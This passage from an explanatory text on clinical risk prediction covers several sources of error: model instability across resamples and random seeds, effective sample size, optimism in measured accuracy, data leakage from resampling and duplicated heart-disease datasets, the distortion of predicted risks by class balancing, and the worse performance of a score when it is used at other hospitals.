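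For the 2012 Singapore score, step 3 would require finding new cluster centres, regrouping the patients without an arrest, and retraining every support vector machine. Each resampled dataset would contain only about 27 of the original 43 arrest patients.

Riley and Collins ran the check on several models of death within 30 days in GUSTO-I:

| Model | Patients (deaths) | Average MAPE, percentage points | One patient's original risk and range |
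|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 7 predictors | 40,830 (2,851) | 0.3 | |
| Logistic regression, 7 predictors | 300 (21) | 3 | 50%: 10% to 80% |
| Lasso, 7 predictors | 752 (53) | 1.9 | 40%: 20% to 60% |
| Lasso, 7 predictors and 20 useless ones | 752 (53) | 2.9 | 30%: 10% to 60% |
| Random forest, software defaults | 752 (53) | 4.7 | 10%: 0% to 50% |
| Random forest, trees 3 splits deep | 752 (53) | 1.9 | Similar to the lasso with 7 predictors |

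An average change of 1.9 points is more than a quarter of the average risk, which was 7%. Risks varied this much even though the 752 patients met the minimum sample size for seven predictors. Setting aside 300 of them to recalibrate the shallow forest raised its average MAPE from 1.9 to 4.5 points, mainly because it left fewer patients for training.

The check can only reveal instability within the population the sample represents, and Riley and colleagues warn that a small, unrepresentative sample may make a model look more stable than it is. This matters for a study like the Singapore one, which recruited only during office hours. Stability is also different from accuracy. A model that gave every patient the average risk would be very stable but useless for choosing whom to monitor.

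### Variation from the sample and from the random seed

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting values and the order in which it processes patient records. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so training on the same data with a new seed can give a different model.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured both kinds of variation. They trained each type of model 100 times on new samples, then 100 times on one fixed sample with different seeds, and applied all the models to the same 10,000 test patients. They used two measures:

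- The prediction interval width is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a patient's 100 predicted risks.
- The decision flip rate is the share of all pairs of models that put the patient on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. It can only reach about 0.5, when the models split evenly. A rate of 0.3 means that about 18% of the models disagree with the rest.

The simulated data had five predictors, two of them useless, and a risk threshold of about 53%. The models were a logistic regression with 6 parameters, a neural network with one hidden layer and 281 parameters, and another with two hidden layers and 33,841 parameters. Their average accuracy was between 73% and 74% with 500 training patients and about 74% with 5,000. The table gives the results for patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, just below the threshold.

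| | Logistic regression | One-layer network | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Width, percentage points** | | | |
| New samples of 500 | 26.0 | 38.9 | 49.1 |
| New samples of 5,000 | 8.1 | 12.8 | 15.4 |
| New seeds, same 500 | 0 | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| New seeds, same 5,000 | 0 | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| **Decision flip rate** | | | |
| New samples of 500 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| New samples of 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
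| New seeds, same 500 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| New seeds, same 5,000 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

In a small hospital dataset, the choice of patients probably matters much more than the seed. In Miller and Blume's results with 500 patients, the widths from new seeds were just over a quarter of those from new samples, compared with more than half with 5,000 patients. These figures only partly support their description of the two sources of variation as comparable. The variation from seeds is also easier to reduce, because developers can average the predictions of many networks trained with different seeds.

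Logistic regression isn't always more stable than a neural network. When Miller and Blume added squares and products of the predictors, bringing the number of parameters to 21, the width with samples of 500 was 40.7 points, slightly more than for the one-layer network. The simple regression's predictions also varied with the random seed when they fitted it by stochastic gradient descent, the random step-by-step method they used for the networks.

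When the experiment was repeated on GUSTO-I, with a decision threshold of about 7%, the neural networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression. The variation was greatest for high-risk patients, but it changed few decisions, because a patient whose predicted risk moves between 30% and 60% stays above the threshold.

### Effective sample size

An interval can be hard to explain to a patient. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, proposed expressing the uncertainty as a number of people instead. A patient's effective sample size is the number of similar patients whose plain average outcome would be as uncertain as the model's prediction. Its formula is

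N* = p(1 − p) ÷ Var(p̂)

Here p is the predicted risk and Var(p̂) is the variance of that prediction across models trained on different samples. If a patient's risk is 20% and the standard deviation across models is 4 percentage points, N* is 0.16 ÷ 0.0016, or 100 patients.

The original method worked for regression. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues extended it to machine learning in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (2025). They compared five models trained on the 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I. In patients from other countries, all five had an AUROC of 0.82 or 0.83 and were fairly well calibrated.

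| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net (a penalised regression) | 1,930 | 59 |
| XGBoost (trees that correct one another's errors) | 353 | 3 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 |

For a patient with a 7% risk, reducing the effective sample size from 2,532 to 4 raises the standard deviation from about half a percentage point to about 13 points, nearly twice the risk itself. The random forest was trained on 23,034 patients and ranked new ones as well as most of the other models, but its typical prediction was no more certain than the average outcome of four people. Thomassen and colleagues used the software's default settings for the forest, and more careful tuning might have helped.

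The measure assumes that the model is correct, so a prediction can be biased even when its effective sample size is large. The measure also depends on a good estimate of the variance. In simulations, the ordinary bootstrap substantially overestimated the effective sample size of random forests, making them look too stable. Simulating new outcomes from the fitted model worked better.

### A patient whose interval crosses the threshold

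Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a model developed from 500 GUSTO-I patients. For one heart attack patient, the estimated risk of dying within 30 days is 24%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 58%. By the formula above, that interval corresponds to an effective sample size of roughly 11.

Suppose a hospital gives extra monitoring to patients with a risk of 15% or more. This patient qualifies, but if the predicted log-odds follow a bell curve, about one in five equally reasonable models would put them below the threshold. If the threshold were 5%, the whole interval would be above it, so the uncertainty would not affect the decision.

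With a threshold of 15%, a clinician who has to decide immediately should usually still go by the best single estimate and monitor the patient. But the best estimate may not be the one the model's equation gives. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The equation gives 5.1%, but the average across the bootstrap models is 4.7%, so he would not choose a biopsy based on the average.

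If there is time, the wide interval is a reason to get more information, such as a repeat blood test, a heart scan or a senior colleague's opinion. The clinician could also rely less on the score and more on their own examination for this patient.

It is less clear whether to tell the patient about the interval. Members of patient groups told Riley and colleagues they would generally want to know how uncertain their prediction was. Others worry that this would confuse or frighten people, and Riley and colleagues do not recommend telling every patient. For those who want to know, Thomassen and colleagues suggest wording such as "this number is effectively based on" 11 people similar to you. Patients can easily understand this and ask useful questions, such as whether any of the 11 were women.

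### Whether one patient's risk can be known

A larger dataset would narrow this patient's interval, but Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that the risk would still be uncertain. Part of their argument rests on the reference class problem in philosophy. A predicted risk of 24% means that about 24 of every 100 people with the same measurements would die. However, each patient belongs to many groups, and adding a predictor puts them in a different group with a different risk, so no single group gives the patient's true risk.

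To study the choices behind a model, Barreñada and colleagues predicted whether ovarian tumours were cancerous in 100 patients from Leuven, Belgium. They combined 33 ways of modelling the data, 6 ways of defining the measurements or handling missing values, and 3 hospitals as sources of training data, giving 594 combinations. For each sample size, they trained every combination on 100 samples of that size, making 59,400 models. The larger samples came from synthetic data that imitated real patients.

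| Training patients | Average 95% range, one method and new samples | Average 95% range, all 59,400 models |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points |

More data nearly eliminated the variation from sampling but did little to reduce variation from other sources. With 10,000 training patients, an average of 11% of the models still disagreed with the majority about whether a given patient should have surgery. The average AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 throughout.

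Other studies also find that modelling choices affect patients' estimated risks. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, trained five models on the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Two types of logistic regression and a neural network all had an AUROC of 0.84, but for one patient the regressions gave risks of 1.1% and 2.8% and the network gave 1.2%. The usual threshold, 2%, falls between these estimates. According to *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, the choice of cardiovascular model could wrongly make 3.8 million people in England eligible for statins, mostly depending on whether the model allows for changes in disease rates over time.

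Barreñada and colleagues accept the usual reply that a model can improve decisions on average even if its individual risks are unreliable. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020) provide a good test of this in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*. Using British primary care records, they built 1,000 models of ten-year cardiovascular risk at each of several sample sizes. For women with a risk of 9% to 10%, the middle 90% of predictions typically spanned 14.4 percentage points across models built on the minimum sample size of 1,434, compared with 1.6 points across models built on 100,000 women. Yet the median net benefit, which weighs correct treatment decisions against false alarms, rose only from 0.020 to 0.022, equivalent to two more women correctly treated per 1,000.

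Net benefit changed so little partly because decisions flip most often for patients near the threshold. At the threshold, the expected benefit of treatment equals the expected harm, so a wrong decision there makes little difference on average.

The 39-point range probably overstates the uncertainty a patient in Leuven would face with a well-chosen model, because it includes models trained in Rome and Malmö and some that would have made decisions worse. Testing can exclude the harmful ones, but models that perform well on average can still give the same patient different risks. When Pate and colleagues kept only the best-discriminating third of their models trained on 10,000 women, the ranges narrowed by less than a fifth.

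The reply about average benefit is convincing for large datasets but weaker for small ones, where the average benefit is also unstable. Barreñada and colleagues measured usefulness on a scale where 1 is the maximum and 0 or less means no use. With a single modelling method, the median was 0.05 for models trained on 400 patients and 0.20 for those trained on 2,000. Some of the 400-patient models were of no use, although each training sample would have included about 148 cancers, more than three times the number of arrests in the 2012 Singapore study.

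A hospital could justify using a score to decide who gets a monitored bed if it first showed that doing so benefits patients on average. This holds even if nobody should use the score to tell a patient that their personal risk is exactly 24%.

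## Why accuracy measured on a small dataset is uncertain and often too high

To show that a risk score works on average, a hospital has to measure its accuracy, which is difficult with a small dataset. The result depends on a few dozen events, so chance can push it up or down. The way developers build and test the model also tends to make the measured accuracy too high.

### Sampling error

Suppose a hospital tests a finished score on new patients and does everything right. The AUROC would still differ from one group of patients to the next. The Hanley-McNeil formula is a standard way to estimate by how much:

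SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁n₀)

A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of patients with the event and n₀ is the number without. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random event patients both score higher than one random patient without the event. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one random event patient scores higher than both of two random patients without the event.

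For the 2012 Singapore score, A is 0.781, n₁ is 43 and n₀ is 882, so Q₁ is 0.641 and Q₂ is 0.685. The standard error is √(67.5 ÷ 37,926), or 0.042, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.86. By the usual convention, that range covers scores from barely reasonable to strong.

The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of arrests. Narrowing it to plus or minus 0.04 would take about 200 arrests, or about 4,300 patients at the Singapore event rate.

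Sensitivity is even less certain. At the cut-off that Ong and colleagues chose, the score flagged 35 of the 43 arrests, or 81%, with a 95% interval (by Wilson's method) from 67% to 90%. One more flagged arrest would have made it 84%, with an interval from 70% to 92%. The data are therefore consistent with a score that misses one arrest in three or one in ten. Specificity can be measured fairly well even in a small study of a rare event, because most patients don't have the event. Here it was 72%, with an interval from 69% to 75%, based on 882 patients without an arrest.

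These intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that the score and its cut-off were final before anyone saw the patients' outcomes.

### Testing a model on the patients used to build it

The simplest way to test a model is on the same patients used to develop it. Statisticians call the result apparent performance. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, show how misleading it can be with data from CRASH-2, a trial of 20,207 injured patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They drew 500 samples at each of several sizes, from 200 to 10,000 patients, and fitted a logistic regression to each sample using four real predictors and ten pure noise predictors. The AUROC with all the data was 0.815. In small samples, the apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average it was much too high.

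Developers have several ways to avoid or correct this optimism, the gap between apparent performance and performance in new patients, and each makes different use of the events. With the 43 Singapore arrests, the methods would work as follows:

| Method | Arrests used to build each model | Arrests used to test |
|---|---|---|
| Random 70:30 split | 30 | 13 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 38 or 39 | All 43, in groups of 4 or 5 |
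| Leave-one-out | 42 or 43 | All 43, one at a time |
| Bootstrap | About 27 different patients, some of them repeated | All 43, including those 27 |

A random split wastes the most data. It removes 13 arrests from the training data, and 13 are too few for a useful test. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, an AUROC of 0.781 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.93. Collins and colleagues advise against splitting and note that many researchers wrongly see it as a strength. Splitting also lets developers who dislike the result reshuffle the patients and try again.

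Cross-validation divides the patients into groups called folds. It builds a model on all but one fold, tests it on the fold left out, and repeats this for every fold. The final model can then use all the patients. Each test model has slightly less data than the final one, which makes the accuracy estimate a little pessimistic. The estimate also depends on how the patients happen to be divided, and repeating the process with new folds reduces this dependence.

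Leave-one-out cross-validation tests each patient on a model trained on all the others, so it needs no random division into folds. But any two of its models share 923 of their 924 training patients, so comparing them shows very little about how much the model would change with a different sample. Leave-one-out can also underestimate accuracy. For example, a model with no predictors might give each patient the arrest rate among the other 924, which is 42/924 (4.55%) for a patient who had an arrest and 43/924 (4.65%) for one who did not. Every arrest patient then scores lower than every other patient, so the AUROC is 0 when it should be 0.5. This problem matters much less for a model with real predictors.

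Bootstrap correction starts from the apparent AUROC and subtracts an estimate of the optimism. The computer draws a resampled dataset, as in the check for instability, builds a model on it, and tests that model twice:

optimism = Σ(Bootᵦ − Origᵦ) ÷ B

corrected AUROC = apparent AUROC − optimism

Bootᵦ is the AUROC of bootstrap model b on the resampled patients, Origᵦ is its AUROC on the original dataset, and B is the number of resamples. This method uses every patient to build the final model.

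The standard bootstrap tests each model on all the original patients, about 63% of whom were also used to build it. According to *Beyond AUC*, a 2026 review of cancer models, this method can still overestimate performance in small samples, and a variant called the .632+ bootstrap may do better. The variant gives more weight to the patients left out of each resample. The difference should matter most for methods such as random forests, which can fit their training data almost perfectly.

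### Picking the best result

All of these methods can fail if developers make choices outside them, such as which algorithm to report. Mohiuddin, Hossain and Sayeed (2026), in *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks*, compared twelve models on 303 records of patients with suspected heart disease. In their original analysis, which used a single 80:20 split, one of the neural networks had the highest AUROC. They then repeated five-fold cross-validation five times, which gave 25 test sets. The network's average AUROC was 0.893, the second lowest of the twelve. CatBoost, a decision-tree method, had the highest average at 0.909, which was not significantly different from logistic regression's 0.906.

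The network probably scored highest the first time by luck. With a test set of 61 patients, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives the AUC a standard error of about 0.039, close to the variation that Mohiuddin and colleagues observed. This error is more than twice the 0.017 gap between their best and worst models, so a single split could not reliably identify the best one.

If developers test twelve equally good models with independent errors and report the highest measured AUROC, that figure will on average be 1.63 standard errors too high. With the Singapore standard error of 0.042, that is 0.07. In practice the errors are correlated, because developers test all the models on the same patients. With a correlation of 0.8, the inflation would be about 0.03, enough to turn a true AUROC of 0.78 into a reported 0.81.

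Tuning a single algorithm has the same effect. Most machine-learning methods have settings, such as the depth of a tree or the strength of a penalty, and developers usually try many combinations. If they choose the combination with the best cross-validated AUROC and report that AUROC, they have selected it partly for luck. Mohiuddin and colleagues avoided this with nested cross-validation, which chooses the settings through a second round of cross-validation inside each training set, without using the test patients.

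Bootstrap correction can underestimate optimism when tuning is not repeated in each resample. In *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures* (2026), the developers tuned their model once and kept the same settings in all 200 resamples. They acknowledge that their estimate of optimism is therefore a lower bound.

Choosing the cut-off on the same data can also inflate the sensitivity, which is easy to overlook. With 43 arrests, each one changes the sensitivity by 2.3 percentage points, so the cut-off that looks best will often be one that several arrest patients happen to score just above. Among new patients, some similar ones would score below it, and their arrests would be missed. Developers can avoid this by setting the cut-off beforehand on medical grounds. Otherwise, they can repeat the choice in every resample and correct the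 sensitivity for optimism too.

### A model with 46 events

A bootstrap correction can make a model look reliable without fixing most of these problems. Gao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a MACE risk prediction model based on CCTA-derived quantitative parameters*, used CT scans of the coronary arteries to predict MACE within a year. Their 280 patients came from one hospital in Shenyang, China, and 46 had an event. The team compared 29 characteristics between patients with and without an event, put 14 of them into a logistic regression, and kept eight. The apparent C-index (the same as the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome) was 0.936. Using 1,000 bootstrap resamples, the team estimated the optimism at 0.019, which gave a corrected C-index of 0.917.

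Gao and colleagues report 3.3 events per variable (46 events for 14 variables). They accept that this is low but argue that the corrected C-index suggests the risk of overfitting is under control. Counting all 29 candidate variables gives 1.6 events per variable, slightly lower than in the 2012 Singapore study.

The correction can remove only the optimism that comes from steps repeated in each resample. Every resample estimates the β's again, so the correction can remove optimism from that step. It can remove optimism from choosing the predictors only if every resample also repeats the screening, which Gao and colleagues do not report doing. Screening matters because they let through any characteristic with a P value below 0.1, so about three of the 29 would have passed even if all were unrelated to the outcome. *Derivation of a novel risk assessment model of venous thromboembolism* (2026)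 describes a more thorough approach, in which the whole process, including the selection of predictors, was repeated in every resample even though the dataset had 680 events, many more than Gao and colleagues had.

The reported calibration slope gives some reason to think the true optimism is larger than 0.019, though the calculation is rough. The expected slope is about 1 − P/LR, by the relation behind the shrinkage formula. If the log-odds follow a bell curve in both groups, an AUROC of 0.936 in these 280 patients corresponds to an LR of about 126. The expected slope is then about 0.94 for eight parameters, 0.89 for 14 and 0.77 for 29. Gao and colleagues report 0.924, which suggests that their resamples refitted only the eight final predictors.

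Even a complete bootstrap would leave other errors untouched:

- **Sampling error.** The correction moves the estimate without making it more precise. With 46 events, a C-index of 0.917 has an interval from about 0.86 to 0.97.
- **The outcome.** Thirty of the 46 events were hospital readmissions for unstable angina, and only five were deaths or heart attacks. Doctors who had seen a worrying scan may have been quicker to readmit the patient, which would make the scan look more predictive than it is.
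- **Follow-up.** The team enrolled patients until December 2023 and ended follow-up on 31 December 2023. Some patients scanned that year could have counted as event-free after only weeks or months.

The paper also reports a sensitivity of 92.3% at the cut-off, which is impossible with 46 events, because identifying 42 of them would give 91.3% and identifying 43 would give 93.5%.

Gao and colleagues also tested the model on 288 patients from three other hospitals and report an AUROC of 0.932. There are reasons to doubt this result, which would otherwise be strong evidence. The table for these patients has the same average ages, heights and body mass indexes as the table for the original 280, with identical standard deviations and P values, so at least part of it must be a copying error. Several predictors also fell to near chance level, which is an AUROC of 0.5. Plaque length alone fell from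 0.823 to 0.483 and the calcium score from 0.808 to 0.538, so it is hard to see how the combined model could have stayed almost as accurate as before.

Other researchers would struggle to check the result because the published equation does not work with the units in the paper's tables. For an average patient without an event, it gives a log-odds of about 245, or a risk of practically 100%. The team probably rescaled some measurements first, but a user would need to know how.

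### A 99% accurate classifier

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during development. Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, reconstructed a case in which it produced an accuracy of 99%. The data came from a telephone health survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The original team, Iacobescu and colleagues, had proceeded in this order:

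1. They started with 306,939 people, about 8% of whom had heart disease.
2. They used SMOTE to create artificial people with heart disease by interpolating between similar real ones.
3. They applied a cleaning step called edited nearest neighbours (ENN), which deletes records that look more like the opposite group. This left 472,485 records.
4. Only then did they split the records at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.
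5. They trained several models. The best was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the two training records most similar to each test record and predicts from their outcomes.

The leak comes from doing step 2 before step 4. Suppose a woman with heart disease ends up in the test set. SMOTE may already have used her record to create an almost identical artificial one, which may be in the training set, labelled as heart disease. The classifier can then classify her correctly by matching her to that record, without having learned anything general about heart disease.

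Eltawil and colleagues rebuilt this procedure, then tried a version that split the data first and resampled only the training part. They also tried undersampling, which balances the training data by discarding some of the people without heart disease. The table shows the accuracy of each version.

| Model | Published | Rebuilt with the leak | Resampling in training data only | Undersampling in training data only |
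|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The nearest-neighbour model's accuracy fell from 92% in the rebuilt version to 77% without the leak. Logistic regression's accuracy fell further, by 17 points, even though the model has too few parameters to memorise individual records. The near-copies, which Eltawil and colleagues mainly blame, therefore cannot explain the whole drop.

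The rest of the drop probably comes from changes to the test set. In the leaking version, roughly half of the test records had heart disease, compared with 8% of real people. Judging by the totals, ENN had also deleted about 90,000 ambiguous records, which are the hardest for any model to classify. The leaking version therefore tested every model on records that were easier to classify than those of a real population.

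None of the corrected models is more accurate than predicting "no heart disease" for everyone, which would be correct for about 92% of the real survey population.

This dataset included more than 300,000 people, so the error came from the procedure, not from a small sample. Small datasets are just as open to it. Researchers can avoid it at any sample size by splitting the data first and then carrying out every data-dependent step, including scaling, selecting predictors and resampling, within the training part. In cross-validation, this means repeating those steps for every fold.

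Leakage can also happen when one patient has several recordings. Eltawil and colleagues cite a study of brain scans in which splitting the data by image instead of by patient raised measured accuracy by 30% to 50%. In *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* (2026), several models reached 100% accuracy when the researchers left duplicate recordings in the data.

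### Copied patients in public heart data

Many heart disease models come from one small public dataset. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) contains records from four hospitals, but researchers have mostly used the 303 patients from Cleveland. Each record has 13 predictors, such as age, chest-pain type and cholesterol, and shows whether the patient had heart disease. People have since copied, merged and re-uploaded these records many times:

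| File | Rows | Different records | Relation to the Cleveland data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statlog (Heart) | 270 | 270 | All from Cleveland |
| Tripled Cleveland file | 891 | 297 | Three copies of each record |
| Popular file on Kaggle, a data-sharing site | 1,025 | 302 | All from Cleveland |
| Combined file on IEEE DataPort | 1,190 | 918 | Includes both Cleveland and Statlog |

Jian, Li and colleagues (2024) created the tripled file for *Feature elimination and stacking framework for accurate heart disease detection*. They removed six incomplete records, copied the other 297 to make 891 rows, then split the rows 80:20 into training and test sets. Because they copied the records before splitting them, about 96% of the test rows had at least one exact copy in the training data. Their final model had an accuracy of 92.67% on the original 297 records and 99.25% on the tripled file. They present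 the higher figure as their main result and recommend the model for diagnosing heart disease.

Jian and colleagues also trained models on the Cleveland data and tested them on the combined file, which they describe as independent. IEEE DataPort's *Heart Disease Dataset (Comprehensive)* lists Cleveland and Statlog among that file's five sources, so 573 of its 1,190 rows describe Cleveland patients, which makes the test invalid. The overlap does not fully explain the random forest's 98.97% accuracy, however. If the model classified all 573 of those rows correctly, it must also have classified about 98% of the other patients correctly, but its accuracy on held-out Cleveland patients was only 88%.

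The 1,025-row file is more widespread, with 386,000 downloads by November 2026. Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, matched its rows to the original data and found only 302 different patients, all from Cleveland. If the copies are spread fairly evenly across patients, a random 80:20 split would leave nearly every test row with a copy in the training data. Researchers often do not realise that the rows are repeated Cleveland records. *Heart disease prediction using rough neutrosophic sets and dual-attention neural networks* (2026) describes them as a merger of records from four hospitals, and *The Efficacy of Machine-Learning-Supported Smart System for Heart Disease Prediction* (2022) treats them as separate from the 303 Cleveland records.

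Removing duplicates fixes the leak but not the other errors in these files. Pattabhi found that the 1,025-row file and a 303-row Kaggle copy also reverse the outcome labels, so 1 means no heart disease. Simmons (2021), in *Investigating Heart Disease Datasets and Building Predictive Models*, had noticed the same reversal in a Kaggle file because younger people seemed to have more heart disease than older ones.

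The reversed outcome labels almost certainly affect the careful comparison by Mohiuddin and colleagues. They report 165 patients with heart disease and 138 without, whereas the original data have 139 with the disease. In their file, patients with chest pain during exercise or more diseased vessels are also less likely to be labeled as having heart disease. Reversing the outcome leaves the AUROC unchanged but swaps sensitivity and specificity. CatBoost's reported sensitivity of 89% would therefore be its specificity, and the model would miss about 21% of patients with heart disease instead of 11%.

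Pattabhi's main finding is that the official chest-pain labels are also reversed. The code for "asymptomatic" marks patients with typical angina, the kind of chest pain that most strongly suggests heart disease. Relabelling the codes did not change the predictions of logistic regression and barely affected the accuracy of tree-based methods. Internal validation therefore could not have revealed the error, even though the error makes the models' explanations wrong. Of 32 papers that reported how a type of chest pain affected risk, 25 got the direction wrong.

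### What balancing does to predicted risks

Even when developers keep resampling within the training data, balancing the two groups changes the risks that a model predicts. A model trained on equal numbers of patients with and without an event learns that the average risk is 50%. If the real data have 43 arrests and 882 other patients, balancing multiplies every patient's odds by 882/43, or 20.5:

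| Real risk | Risk from a model trained on balanced data |
|---|---|
| 0.26% | 5% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 20% | 84% |

The patients stay in the same order of risk, so the AUROC does not show that the stated risks are too high. A hospital that monitored everyone with a stated risk of 5% or more would include patients whose real risk is as low as 0.26%, and would soon run out of beds.

If developers balanced the data for a logistic regression by dropping or duplicating patients at random, they can correct the predictions by subtracting ln(20.5), or about 3.0, from each predicted log-odds. SMOTE and more flexible algorithms can distort the risks in less regular ways, so developers who use them need to recalibrate the predictions on data with the real event rate.

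Developers often balance their data because software labels a patient "high risk" only when the predicted risk is above 50%, and hardly anyone reaches that level when the event is rare. Lowering the cut-off solves this without changing the data, whereas undersampling here would discard 839 of the 882 patients who did not have an arrest. For logistic regression, a cut-off of 4.6% on risks predicted from the original data selects roughly the same patients as a cut-off of 50% on risks predicted from the balanced data.

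## Why a score from one hospital does worse in others

A score built without leakage on thousands of patients from one hospital could still work badly elsewhere. Adding more patients from the same hospital reduces the error due to chance, but not the error due to differences between that hospital and others.

A rough calculation shows how little they help. Suppose that for patients with identical measurements, the log-odds of a cardiac arrest vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.4, because of things the score doesn't measure. The gap between two randomly chosen hospitals then has a standard deviation of 0.57. With only 43 arrests in the 2012 Singapore study, the overall log-odds also have a standard error of 0.16, so the total error at a second hospital is

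√(0.57² + 0.16²) = 0.59

Ten times as many patients from Singapore General Hospital would cut the standard error to 0.05, but the total error only to 0.57. With or without the extra patients, the predicted odds at the second hospital would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.8.

The 0.4 figure is an assumption, but not an extreme one. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of a COVID-19 mortality model in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The 95% prediction interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) in a new group ran from 0.23 to 1.89. The same model could predict about four times as many deaths as occurred in one place and about half as many as occurred in another.

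### A different mix of patients or a different relation

Hospitals can differ in their case mix (how many patients of each kind they see). They can also differ in how predictors relate to the outcome, so that patients with the same measurements have different risks at different hospitals. The two affect a score's accuracy in different ways.

The table shows the well-calibrated score from the earlier toy example applied to three other hospitals with 1,000 patients each. The score gives three groups of patients risks of 1%, 8% and 40%.

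| | Original hospital | Different mix | Better care for the high group | Higher risk in every group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the low, middle and high groups | 800, 150, 50 | 100, 800, 100 | 800, 150, 50 | 800, 150, 50 |
| Actual arrest rates | 1%, 8%, 40% | 1%, 8%, 40% | 1%, 8%, 16% | 2%, 15%, 58% |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| O:E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Calibration slope | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

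AUROC falls most at the hospital with a different patient mix, even though every stated risk there is still correct. Most of its patients are in the middle-risk group, so they are harder to rank. AUROC falls less at the hospital with better care, but the score there gives a 40% risk for patients whose true risk is 16%. Comparing AUROCs alone would therefore not identify the hospital where the stated risks are wrong.

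Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that the effect of a new case mix depends on whether the predictors are causes or effects of the outcome. When they are causes of a future event, as age and cholesterol are of a later heart attack, a new case mix means a different spread of ages and cholesterol levels, which changes the AUROC but not the calibration. When they are effects of a disease the patient already has, such as ECG changes during a heart attack, a new case mix means that the disease is more or less common, which changes the calibration but not the AUROC.

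Van Amsterdam simulated the prediction of future events and the detection of existing disease in a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. For future events, a perfectly calibrated model would have an AUROC of about 0.70 in the screening programme, 0.65 in the general practice and 0.61 in the hospital. For existing disease, the AUROC would be 0.76 in all three settings. However, if the model were trained on the screening patients, 20% of whom had the disease, and used in the hospital, where 50% had it, about twice as many patients would have the disease as the model predicted (an O:E ratio of about 2).

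Cardiac scores often mix the two kinds of predictor. The 2012 Singapore score used age, but also blood pressure and oxygen saturation, which can be signs of an illness already under way. For such a score, neither discrimination nor calibration can be assumed to hold at another hospital. The theory has little empirical support so far. Van Amsterdam tested it on data from *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) and found that the AUROC varied more for models of future events than for diagnostic models, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations involved diagnostic models.

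If a score's AUROC and calibration don't change at a new hospital, this may be weak evidence that the score will work well at other hospitals, because the new patients may have been much like those used to develop it.

### What differs between hospitals

A score's AUROC depends partly on which patients are scored. The 2012 Singapore study included only urgent patients. The AUROC might rise in an emergency department that scored every patient, because that would add many low-risk patients who are easy to rank below the sickest. It would probably fall in a cardiac unit that scored only the patients it admitted.

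Exclusions cause a different problem. The Singapore team left out patients without a normal heart rhythm, so its data contain no information about how heartbeat relates to cardiac arrest in those patients. In atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, the gaps between beats vary constantly, which software could misclassify as healthy variability. The share of patients with atrial fibrillation also differs a lot between hospitals. Among patients who had a procedure to open a blocked coronary artery, *A machine learning model for predicting ischemic and bleeding risk* (Iftikhar, 2026) reports atrial fibrillation in 8% of those in the United Arab Emirates and 18% of those in an American hospital database.

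A score can do worse in a new hospital because the predictors are measured differently there. For example, troponin tests (assays) from different manufacturers can give different readings for the same blood. Suppose a score doubles a patient's predicted odds of a heart attack for every doubling of troponin, and the new hospital's assay reads twice as high. Every patient's predicted odds then double, so a predicted risk of 5% becomes 9.5%. The AUROC stays the same because the patients' ranking doesn't change. If the score uses only whether troponin is above a cut-off, the higher readings move some patients across it and not others, so the ranking changes too. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a 2026 review, describes one prominent heart attack score as assay-specific for this kind of reason.

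ECG recorders also differ between hospitals. A device that takes 128 readings a second can time a heartbeat to about 8 milliseconds, and one that takes 250 can time it to 4. Measures of heart rate variability depend on small differences in timing, so the recorder can affect a score that uses them.

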